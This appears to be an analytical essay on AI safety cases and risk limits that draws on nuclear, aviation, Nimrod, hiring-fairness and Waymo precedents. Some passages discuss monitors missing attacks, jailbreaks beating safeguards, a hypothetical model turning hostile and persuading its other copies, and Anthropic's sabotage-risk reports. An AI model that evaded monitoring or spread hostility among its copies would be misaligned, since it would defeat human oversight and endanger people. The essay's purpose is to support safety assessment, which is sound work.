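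The other objections are that AI risk estimates are unreliable, that a general-purpose technology has too many effects for its developer to be responsible for, and that people disagree about how much a life or a future generation is worth. Koessler and colleagues consider the unreliability of the estimates the most serious. On the disagreement about worth, they reply that companies already make these value judgements whenever they release a model, so it would be better to make them openly.

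They conclude that a risk limit should mainly help to set capability thresholds. In an invented example, the limit for AI-assisted biological attacks is 1 in 100,000 a year. The developer expects ten groups a year to attempt an attack, and thinks each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the model's safeguards. If the model raised a group's chance of success by one percentage point, the added risk would be 10 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the limit. The developer should therefore set the capability threshold where the model raises the chance by 0.1 percentage points, and find a test that shows when a model has reached that level. Staff can then make most decisions with the test, which is more reliable than a fresh estimate of the risk.

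A limit can also inform a decision directly. If the risk estimate for a new model exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests, or tell its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto. But Koessler and colleagues do not want the limit alone to determine the decision in either use until estimates improve.

This is sensible advice about an unreliable number, but it weakens their argument. They allow a company to learn that a capability threshold permits too much risk and still keep the threshold because the capability is so beneficial. That is close to the after-the-fact reasoning a limit was supposed to prevent. Giving an outside regulator the veto would help. The advice also fits poorly with a safety case that passes or fails depending on whether the estimated risk is below a catastrophe threshold.

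### Where AI differs from reactors and aircraft

The Concorde calculation started from an accident rate, and no such rate exists for AI catastrophes. Nuclear engineers had also seen few major accidents, but they had failure records for reactor parts. In a simplified example from HSE, the pumps that supply water to the boilers fail once in 100 years and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands. The chance of both failing together is one in ten million a year, as long as no common cause can disable both. An AI developer can measure how often its filters and monitors fail, but these safeguards are much more likely to share a flaw than a pump and a shutdown system are.

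Even in 1992, HSE made an exception for software. It would not accept a claim that software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, because nobody could test every combination of inputs. An operator who needed higher reliability had to back up the computer with a simpler system that didn't depend on software. By that standard, an AI developer could not claim that a monitoring model misses only one attack in a million. For that level of reliability, it would need a different kind of safeguard as well, such as a physical limit on what the monitored AI can reach.

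The FAA also makes an exception to its numerical limits for cabin evacuation equipment. It found that too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probabilities, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. AI regulators could do the same for risks they can't quantify.

Open-ended use causes a different problem, because a regulator can't divide a total limit among hazards without a list of them. The Concorde regulators could assume 100 catastrophic failure conditions because an aircraft has a known set of functions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that risk management normally starts from a system's intended use, whereas the possible misuses of a frontier model depend on its prompts, its tools and the products around it. They add that most organisations do not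 list misuse scenarios systematically. Koessler and colleagues propose narrowing the limit to cases such as single events that cause large-scale harm, where no downstream company could be held responsible. This makes the task easier, but a disaster that began in another company's product might then not count towards any company's limit.

The people who bear the risk of AI may get little of the benefit. HSE recognised this problem with dams, which endanger people living nearby while supplying people further away. It concluded that the public and Parliament, rather than experts, should decide whether the benefits of nuclear power justified the risks. That works reasonably well when most of the people at risk can vote in the same country. But an AI developer's customers and possible victims can be anywhere, and no parliament represents them all. Koessler and colleagues accept that an AI limit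 may have to count harm worldwide. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit. However, a national regulator has little claim to decide for people in other countries.

Irreversible outcomes are the hardest to fit into the scheme. HSE considered a risk tolerable only if people kept it under review and reduced it when they could, and nobody could do this after human extinction. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for irreversible harm, but it isn't clear how large. If the Dutch rule applied to the death of eight billion people, the limit would be about one in 60 billion trillion a year. Even the rule that keeps expected deaths equal would allow only one in 80 trillion. Nobody designed either rule for this purpose, and no argument about an AI system could be reliable enough to support such a low figure. A regulator would have to defend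 a much higher limit on other grounds or forbid any system that might plausibly cause extinction.

### Several developers and one total

The public cares about the combined risk from all AI developers, so a limit for each one is useful only if somebody controls the total. HSE faced this problem with reactors. In 1988 it suggested that a whole programme of modern reactors should have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a considerable accident. In the 1992 revision it kept the principle that there must be some maximum, but applied a limit to each plant because it didn't know how risky future designs would be and expected competing companies to propose new stations one at a time. It also left out French reactors, some of which could in principle cause an accident that affected southern England.

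All of these difficulties are at least as bad for AI. Suppose the world could agree on a total risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and divided it equally among five developers, giving each 1 in 50,000. If a sixth developer arrived, each share would fall to 1 in 60,000, and a company that had barely met its old limit would exceed the new one. The existing companies would have a strong reason to keep the newcomer out. If the regulator let the newcomer in without reducing the other shares, the total would exceed the limit.

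British nuclear regulation suggests a partial solution to the problem of limiting the combined risk from several developers. The law limits the radiation dose that a member of the public may receive from nuclear sites to 1 millisievert a year, and guidance cited by the Office for Nuclear Regulation advises keeping the dose from any one source below 0.3 millisieverts. Because the lower figure applies even when there is only one source, two more can be added later without breaking the legal limit. An AI regulator could similarly limit each developer to a twentieth of the total permitted risk. The first developer would get the same allowance as the twentieth, but the regulator would have to refuse the twenty-first. The scheme would not cover foreign developers unless their governments joined it.

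Measuring each company's share by the risk it adds again requires deciding whether the baseline should include rival models. Koessler and colleagues warn that if it includes models rivals are expected to release, every company can excuse its own recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless.

### Calls for a number, and the charge of false precision

Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They propose no figures and leave X and Y for others to choose.

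In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged companies trying to build superhuman AI to at least calculate the probability of losing control of it. He compared this to the work physicists did before the first nuclear test in 1945, when they considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A published estimate would let outsiders see how much risk a company was asking them to accept. But the physicists could use known laws to compare the energy that a reaction in the air would release with the energy it would lose. No similar theory predicts whether an AI system will escape control, so a calculation would consist mostly of assumptions about how the system behaves.

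Critics object that numerical risk limits give false precision. Koessler and colleagues, who favour limits, worry that a company could pick the estimate it wanted and give it "an added veneer of plausibility". The objection is serious, but older regulators addressed it without abandoning numbers. HSE warned against taking a calculated chance of one in a million literally, and read it as meaning that the event was about 100 times less likely than a familiar risk, such as dying in a car accident this year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells inspectors not to argue over small corrections that would bring an estimate just under a target, and to take a pessimistic view when a plant only just passes.

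Estimates of AI risk are so much less certain than those for nuclear power and aviation that they may not distinguish between risks that differ by a factor of 100. The aviation rule against single failures could be more useful, because an evaluator can apply it without estimating any probability. A developer would have to show that no single failure, such as a missed warning or a successful jailbreak, could lead to a catastrophe.

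## The Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case was wrong

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet's safety case, finished by 2005, had listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

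The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes, and he published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. Critics of safety cases cite it as evidence that the method makes people complacent, while defenders think people used a good method badly. AI researchers now disagree about safety cases in much the same way.

### A fire without a broken part

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a bay containing a pipe that carried very hot air. The design flaws had built up over twenty years. The manufacturer fitted the pipe in about 1969, added an air-conditioning system that kept it hot in flight in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

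If this account is right, every part of the aircraft did what its designers intended. (The second most likely cause was a leaking fuel coupling.) The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the Ministry of Defence set up after the review, points out in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that the overflow valve and the hot pipe both worked as designed, and that the ground crew had maintained the aircraft correctly. Engineers who added up the failure rates of individual parts would therefore have missed this cause. In an AI safety case, the equivalent would be a catastrophe caused by several subsystems that each passed their own tests.

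### What the authors wrote about the hazard

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority lists several things that the authors got wrong about the danger of fire in the bay:

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition |
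|---|---|
| The bay had a system to detect and put out fires | It had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the pipe cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight on operational aircraft |

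To leak once a fortnight at the claimed rate, the couplings would have needed a combined 26 million hours of flight a year.

Someone could have found each of these mistakes by looking inside the bay, asking a pilot about the pipe or asking a mechanic about leaks. But Haddon-Cave found that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped to write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. Anyone who wanted to see all of it had to use one particular computer terminal at a BAE site.

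### How it passed three organisations

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's summary, describes how the safety case was approved. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fatal one, hazard H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and failed to read the reports carefully. It later classified H73 as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave says the final approval happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

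Three organisations nominally checked the safety case, but each relied on the others, and all of them assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Because they shared this assumption, their three checks gave little more protection than one would have.

The long record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The air force had already lost Nimrods to bird strikes, a stall, and a fire that the crew could not put out. The fleet had also changed. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old in 2004, and the air force had been flying the aircraft harder since the late 1990s. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula from the worked calculation, 15 years without this kind of fire would give an observer with no other information only 60% confidence in another ten years without one. There were also reasons for less confidence, because people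 had grown used to fuel leaks and a hot-air pipe had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thought the burst should have been a "wake up call".

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. A year without serious incidents is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the developer gave it access to email and a code interpreter last month.

### Confirmation bias in authors and reviewers

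People who have to show that an aircraft is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. To argue that a fire in the bay was unlikely, the team preparing the Nimrod safety case needed a fire suppression system, good insulation and a low leak rate, and they had little reason to keep looking once they had something to write under each heading. If their task had been to explain how a fire could start, they would have looked for leaks, and the records contained many, including about 30 from couplings in 1988 alone.

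The reviewer then starts from the author's list. A careful reviewer who checked the entry for H73 could have discovered that the suppression system didn't exist. But the author never identified the danger of fuel overflowing from the valve just ahead of the bay, so a reviewer could have checked every entry and still missed it. Earlier flights had already shown that fuel could escape there and re-enter the fuselage further back.

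The Nimrod is imperfect evidence for this explanation, because Haddon-Cave also found incompetence, rushed work and concealment, any of which could have ruined the document. Still, all four errors in the table made the aircraft look safer than it was, whereas careless mistakes should sometimes make a system look more dangerous. (This is only suggestive, since the Military Aviation Authority picked errors that mattered to the accident.)

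Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies, and notes that they closely match Haddon-Cave's. She has also suggested that a safety case draws the regulator into the author's way of thinking, when the regulator ought to be challenging it. If she is right, a safety case could do harm. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias.

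Some safety engineers are unconvinced. In a mailing-list discussion of a newspaper article, Peter Ladkin (2014), in *The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". A message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety case regulators, and that its writer saw no systematic bias under either system. These replies suggest that the problem isn't limited to safety cases, but they don't show that it is small, partly because people are not very good at noticing a bias they share with their colleagues.

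*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) rejects some of the criticism as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but considers the worry about confirmation bias credible.

### Bad practice or a bad method

Haddon-Cave blames the way people used safety cases. He calls them "invaluable" when used properly, and he recommended that the ministry keep them. The Nimrod's history gives him some support, because all three design changes came before the ministry required safety cases for military aircraft in 2002. The safety case therefore didn't create the flaws it missed. At worst it made them harder to find, since a reader who believed that the bay had a suppression system had less reason to investigate.

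But the same bad practice recurs. A few years before the Nimrod was lost, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that railway companies relied on outside consultants to write their safety cases, and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what happened in practice. One inspector called the use of consultants "completely ineffective". After the Nimrod reforms, the Military Aviation Authority still found that safety cases were too often just collections of evidence with no argument connecting it. This is probably partly because the work is hard. Even so, if railways and air forces repeatedly misuse safety cases in similar ways, a regulator should expect some AI companies to do so too.

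A single accident can't show how often safety arguments are flawed, but the 1% chance of a flaw assumed in the worked calculation looks optimistic for a safety case that nobody outside the project has tried to refute.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases work. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the method's value "poor", and they have no obvious reason to play down its success, since they work at the University of York, where much of the early research on safety cases took place. The main study they found relied on interviews and a review of earlier literature, which contained little systematic data. They considered reports of big projects that used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

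*Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) cites one of the few figures, an estimate for North Sea oil by the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. It found that savings from avoided accidents were more than twice the total cost of the safety case regime. The estimate counted only insured losses, so the true savings could be larger. But it compared actual accidents with those predicted from the historical record, so the savings could include the effects of the many other changes made offshore after the Piper Alpha explosion. If the historical record included that disaster, almost any later period would look safer by comparison.

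Better studies are hard to do because companies rarely publish their safety cases or share their data, and researchers lack control groups. Hospitals might be more promising, because harm to patients is common enough to measure. But according to THIS Institute's *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety*, the first documented attempt to apply safety cases to clinical pathways was made in a programme that ran only from 2011 to 2016.

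Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence too. They would therefore ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives that cost the same, such as detailed rules written for one industry. They also want researchers to test competing explanations of how safety cases help or harm, although such studies would be expensive. For AI, researchers might plant known flaws in a system, give some reviewers a safety case and others the same evidence without the argument, and count how many flaws each group finds. This could show whether safety cases make reviewers less alert, though not whether they prevent catastrophes.

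### The risk case

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that the job was to manage risk and not to assume safety. A risk case would be a short document giving "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. The regulator or the armed services would write it instead of paying a contractor to, and the people who flew and repaired the aircraft would have a major role.

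Clymer and colleagues borrowed the name for something rather different. They recommend that an evaluator of an AI system read the developer's safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. The evaluator would then hear both sides, as a court does in a trial. (OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases include a related idea, the dissent report.)

Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about what Haddon-Cave meant, but the rejection was much narrower than they imply. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave, and the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records what happened to the rest. The ministry kept the name "safety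 case" because it thought a change would cause confusion, but it accepted Haddon-Cave's definition for military aviation and said it would achieve his intent without the new name. It also agreed in principle to take charge of compiling safety cases, although manufacturers would still provide the initial design case. The ministry's response is not evidence about whether two opposing documents are better than one, because Haddon-Cave had not proposed that.

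Whether a two-sided review would have saved XV230 seems to depend on who wrote the second document. A critic who could read the maintenance records and inspect the aircraft would probably have found the leaks and the missing suppression system, but one who behaved as QinetiQ did would have signed off on the safety case too. So a risk case for an AI system needs an author who has access to the model, the test results and the staff, and whose pay doesn't depend on the system's approval.

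A risk case would also be biased, because its author is arguing for a conclusion too and may exaggerate remote dangers. The evaluator would still have to decide which side is right but, unlike the Nimrod's reviewers, would see some threats that the developer had not chosen to list.

### Greenblatt and Clymer on arguing for a conclusion

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has raised Leveson's worry again, this time about AI. He thinks that writing a safety case would harm researchers' judgement, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. Since people disagree so much about the risks, he would rather have companies collect evidence and publish risk reports, which don't have to conclude that the model is safe.

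Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the 2024 proposal, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from making researchers think more clearly. He gives an example from his own work. Suppose a model turns against people too rarely for testers to see it, but when one copy does, it sends every other copy the argument that persuaded it, and soon all the copies are hostile. Clymer concluded that developers may need to deploy a variety of models that are unlikely to share the same flaw. He says he was thinking about this problem only because he was trying to work out how to write a comprehensive safety case.

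Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is repeating an old complaint about "paper safety", and that a proper safety case is built from evidence about risk gathered throughout development. This would help with safety cases written the week before release, but it doesn't fully answer Greenblatt, because people can gather evidence selectively for years.

Greenblatt and Clymer could both be right about the effects they describe. Clymer was thinking about hypothetical systems and was free to find that an argument didn't work. The Nimrod safety case covered an aircraft already in service, for a customer who believed it was safe. An AI company's staff could be in either position, depending on whether managers would delay a release if the safety case failed.

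Clymer and Greenblatt also disagree more about psychology than about policy. Clymer thinks risk reports are the better choice in the near term, partly because safety cases take more work and would restrict developers more. Greenblatt favours risk analysis particularly where a company would probably go ahead without a convincing safety case. In that situation, the people writing the safety case would be under pressure to find an argument that succeeded.

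## Harmful bias and driverless cars as contrasting uses

Clymer and colleagues limited their definition of a safety case to catastrophes, but noted that in other contexts the term could cover harmful bias. Bias usually causes harm through many separate decisions, as cars do through many separate crashes. A developer can count harms this frequent and use that evidence to check within months whether the claim in a safety case is true.

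### A fairness case for a hiring tool

If a company uses an AI tool to decide which job applicants to interview, the top-level claim of its fairness case might be that the tool will treat two groups of applicants comparably over the next year.

In a trial with 2,000 applicants from each group, the tool selects 600 people from group A (30%) and 420 from group B (21%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign that a procedure disadvantages one group.

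The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the tool selected both groups at the same rate, the standard error of the gap (roughly, the typical size of a gap due to chance) would be about 1.4 percentage points. The actual gap is nine points, or about 6.5 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.63 to 0.78, which is entirely below 0.80. With only 100 applicants per group, the same selection rates would give the same ratio, but the gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The fairness case therefore needs to include the number of applicants as well as the ratio. A few thousand applicants are enough here, whereas the one-in-a-billion claim in the worked calculation needed billions of trials.

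### Fairness measures that conflict

The low ratio doesn't prove that the tool is unfair, because comparable treatment could mean several things:

- Equal selection rates: the tool selects the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: among applicants who would do the job well, the tool selects the same share of each group.
- Equal precision: among the people the tool selects, the same share of each group would do the job well.

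Suppose 800 of the applicants in group A (40%) and 560 of those in group B (28%) would do the job well. The tool selects 480 of the 800 and 336 of the 560, which is 60% of the good applicants in each group. In each group, these people make up 80% of everyone it selects. The tool therefore provides equal opportunity and equal precision but fails the four-fifths rule.

The company could equalise the selection rates by taking 600 people from group B too, but then it couldn't match both precision and the share of good applicants selected across the two groups. To keep precision at 80%, it would have to select 480 of group B's good applicants, or 86% of them, compared with 60% in group A. If it selected only 60% of group B's good applicants, precision there would fall to 56%.

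A better tool would not remove the conflict. In each group, there are two ways to calculate the good applicants selected as a share of all applicants, and they must agree:

selection rate × precision = share of good applicants selected × share of applicants who are good

If the share of good applicants differs between groups, the other three quantities cannot all be equal across groups, unless the tool selects no good applicants.

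The 40% and 28% are also doubtful. A company only sees how well people perform after it hires them, and the managers who rate them may be biased. Measuring selection rates doesn't require these ratings, which is a good reason to use that measure when the ratings look suspect. In the fairness case, the company should explain which measure it chose and why, and report the results on the others. The choice of measure, like the choice of a catastrophe threshold, is a value judgement that testing can't settle.

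### The four-fifths rule in 2026

The company might prefer to adopt the legal rule of thumb and leave the judgement to the government, but that rule's future is uncertain. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which employers and federal agencies have used for nearly 50 years. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of that law. The department's announcement, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, argues that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes even without intent to discriminate.

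The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines. In July the National Law Review reported that the agency expected to act in November, effective January 2027. By October the EEOC had sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but had not yet rescinded the guidelines.

Employers would still have reasons to measure the gap. The EEOC's decision would not bind other agencies that use the guidelines, and *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis by the employment law firm Constangy, predicts that liability for unequal outcomes will outlast them. But a fairness case that relied entirely on the 0.80 figure would lose its justification, even though neither the tool nor the applicants had changed. A case that explained why a given gap was acceptable would be much less vulnerable to such a change.

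### Evidence, and the people to consult

An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case, but its goal need not be safety. *Annexe 5*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, already includes fairness as a possible goal. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) shows what this involves. The project brought together the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the University of York.

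They ask "safe for whom?" of any safety claim. In their example, a diagnostic tool is right for 98 of 100 patients, but the two it gets wrong are the only members of one group. The developer could still truthfully report 98% accuracy.

The same report includes a case study of a tool that predicts high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. Its developers narrowed 476,000 patient records to 42,000, filled in missing values with averages from other patients, and chose models common in the field. Burr and colleagues want a fairness case to justify each of these choices, because any of them could affect some groups more than others. Similarly, a hiring tool that filled gaps in work histories with an average could misjudge applicants, mostly women, who had taken time off to raise children.

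Burr and colleagues also want patients and clinicians involved from the planning stage. Clinicians might point out that the developer expects them to monitor the tool without giving them time to do it. For the hiring tool, the company should consult recruiters and people from both groups, including some whom the tool rejected. A rejected applicant may know that the tool misread a foreign qualification, an error the company's data might never reveal.

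### Ethics and safety in one argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at York, combines ethical and safety claims in a single case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top-level claim is that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on human autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone the system affects. Supporting this claim requires showing that no group bears only risks, that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, and that any trade-offs are justified. A safety argument for the whole system sits below this ethical argument and is supported by arguments about the AI models inside the system.

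One example is a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot has to observe someone who is partly undressed, and a support team can check that it is working properly. Closer monitoring might prevent injuries, but it would also reduce the person's privacy and dignity. An ordinary safety case could include the extra monitoring without mentioning this loss, while a BIG argument would have to justify the loss.

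Habli and colleagues concede that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into specific requirements. Competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether a distribution of risk is fair, so the top-level claim is harder to check than a selection ratio or a crash rate.

### Waymo's case for driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published its method for writing a safety case, but not the case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) makes "absence of unreasonable risk" the top-level goal. The phrase comes from car industry standards, which define a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral values. The goal allows for the cars sometimes hurting people, but doesn't set a limit on how often.

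The case covers the whole taxi service, including dispatch, rider support and the staff who advise cars remotely, so it resembles a case about an AI macrosystem. It applies only within an operational design domain, meaning the areas, roads, weather and other conditions in which the cars may drive themselves.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a new version of its system. For one criterion, the company predicts the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares it with a human benchmark. Another tests how well the car avoids collisions when someone else creates the danger, using a model of a sober, attentive driver as the benchmark. Other criteria cover hacking, traffic law, pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they shouldn't.

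No formula combines the results, because Favarò and colleagues do not think anyone can yet add up such different risks. An internal Safety Board decides whether to approve the new software, how many miles the fleet may drive, how to divide those miles among cities, and how to introduce the software gradually. Limiting the miles reduces the damage if the crash rate is higher than predicted. An AI developer could similarly limit the number of copies it runs.

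Waymo takes some precautions against the confirmation bias that critics saw in the Nimrod case. The people who write the safety case did not develop the methods it assesses, and a separate reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work inside the company. Favarò and colleagues also publish no numerical targets. They want industry and regulators to agree on what to measure before choosing minimum standards. That is reasonable, but in the meantime outsiders can't tell how narrowly a release passed.

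### What the crash record can show

Outsiders can, however, examine driverless cars' crash record. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company's analysis found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. In June, Waymo (2026) published an update covering 220 million miles, with nearly identical results.

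Even in this record, serious crashes are rare enough to leave some uncertainty about the 95% reduction. It represents 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three, compared with a benchmark of about 58. Even if the benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

The human benchmark must be chosen carefully because crash rates vary by place and road type. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues match the human data to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's driving. In an outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers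 in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, though, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. The 68% and 82% aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods and kinds of crash.

All these figures describe past versions of the software. A bad update could reach many cars before crashes revealed the problem, which is a good reason to introduce updates gradually.

### California narrows the scope

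On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Another Waymo car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and no car crashed in the construction zone.

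The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo also stopped using freeways elsewhere. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its operating areas, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

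The DMV narrowed the operational design domain without ending the deployment. It didn't have to dispute the 82% figure, because an average over all roads is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a freeway construction site. The diagnostic tool's 98% accuracy figure had the same problem. The DMV also acted on incidents that a count of injuries would have left out.

An AI developer could narrow a deployment in a similar way, for instance by removing a model's web access. But this prevents a catastrophe only if smaller incidents come first and someone recognises what they have in common. It is also easier to keep a car off a freeway than to keep a general-purpose model away from a dangerous kind of task.

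### How countable harm differs from catastrophe

| | Hiring tool | Driverless taxis | Catastrophe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | an unfair rejection | a crash, graded by severity | one event with, say, thousands of deaths |
| Frequency | potentially many in each round of hiring | about three serious crashes in 271 million miles | none so far |
| Learning from failures | compare the groups after each round | study crashes and near misses, then update the software | study smaller incidents |
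| Baseline | the other group of applicants | human drivers on similar roads | a world without the model, which may contain rival models |
| People affected | applicants | riders and other road users | potentially anyone in the world |
| Who sets the limit | lawmakers, agencies and courts, or the company where the law is unclear | Waymo, subject to state regulators | no settled authority |

The baseline affects what each developer has to prove. Waymo can defend a system that sometimes injures people by showing that human drivers injure people more often. The hiring company can't defend a claim of comparable treatment this way, because a tool could be fairer than the managers it replaced and still disadvantage group B. A frontier developer has no accident rate to compare against, so it must defend an absolute level of risk or estimate how much risk its model adds.

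Frequent harm also lets a developer check whether its warning signs predict harm. Favarò and colleagues distinguish leading indicators, such as hazardous driving behaviour, from lagging indicators, such as collisions. Waymo has data on both, so it can test whether the driving behaviour it considers hazardous predicts collisions. A frontier developer can't check its warning signs against catastrophes.

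### Whether a catastrophe-only case is too narrow

Habli and colleagues call the work on large-scale AI risks essential, but think it leaves major gaps. General-purpose models can also harm individuals when companies build them into medical devices or other safety-critical products. Habli and colleagues also object to assessing a model's abilities apart from any setting. For example, a model can cause a biological attack only with a hostile user who has the necessary resources. This criticism applies more to safety cases that rest on capability tests alone than to those that follow Clymer and colleagues and cover the whole macrosystem and its setting.

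The dressing robot suggests another reason for a broader case. A developer could reduce the risk of a biological attack by having its model refuse every question about viruses or by having staff read every conversation. Either measure would strengthen a catastrophe case, but the developer wouldn't have to mention in it that nurses couldn't get answers or that users lost their privacy.

There are also good reasons to keep the case narrow. Researchers at AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, planned safety cases for future models that would concentrate on loss of control and autonomy. Somebody has to work out what evidence can replace capability tests for such models. Discrimination law and road regulation already give people some protection against ordinary harms. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow focus can produce stronger and more detailed evidence. Burr and colleagues found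 it too difficult to assure the fairness of a whole heart-imaging application, so they narrowed their work to one tool within it.

Combining everything in one case could also weaken the catastrophe threshold, because a developer that has to weigh benefits against risks might argue that a model's medical value justifies a higher chance of catastrophe.

It therefore seems better to keep a separate catastrophe case, with a limit that benefits cannot override, and to make the developer disclose the burdens its safeguards place on other people. The catastrophe and fairness cases should share a description of the system and a log of changes. Otherwise, a team might loosen a filter because it wrongly blocks one group of users, without knowing that the catastrophe case depends on that filter.

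## Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the closest thing to a catastrophe safety case for AI models in use. It began with a pilot report in 2025 and now publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The reports contain long arguments but state their main conclusions in phrases such as "very low".

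### The pilot report of 2025

The pilot dealt with what Anthropic calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model does harm on its own initiative rather than because a person misuses it. Anthropic (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned actions by its models, meaning actions that go against what the developer intended, that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed drafts. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the claim as covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, use inside and outside the company, and future models within a stated scope, so a model outside that scope would need a new argument.

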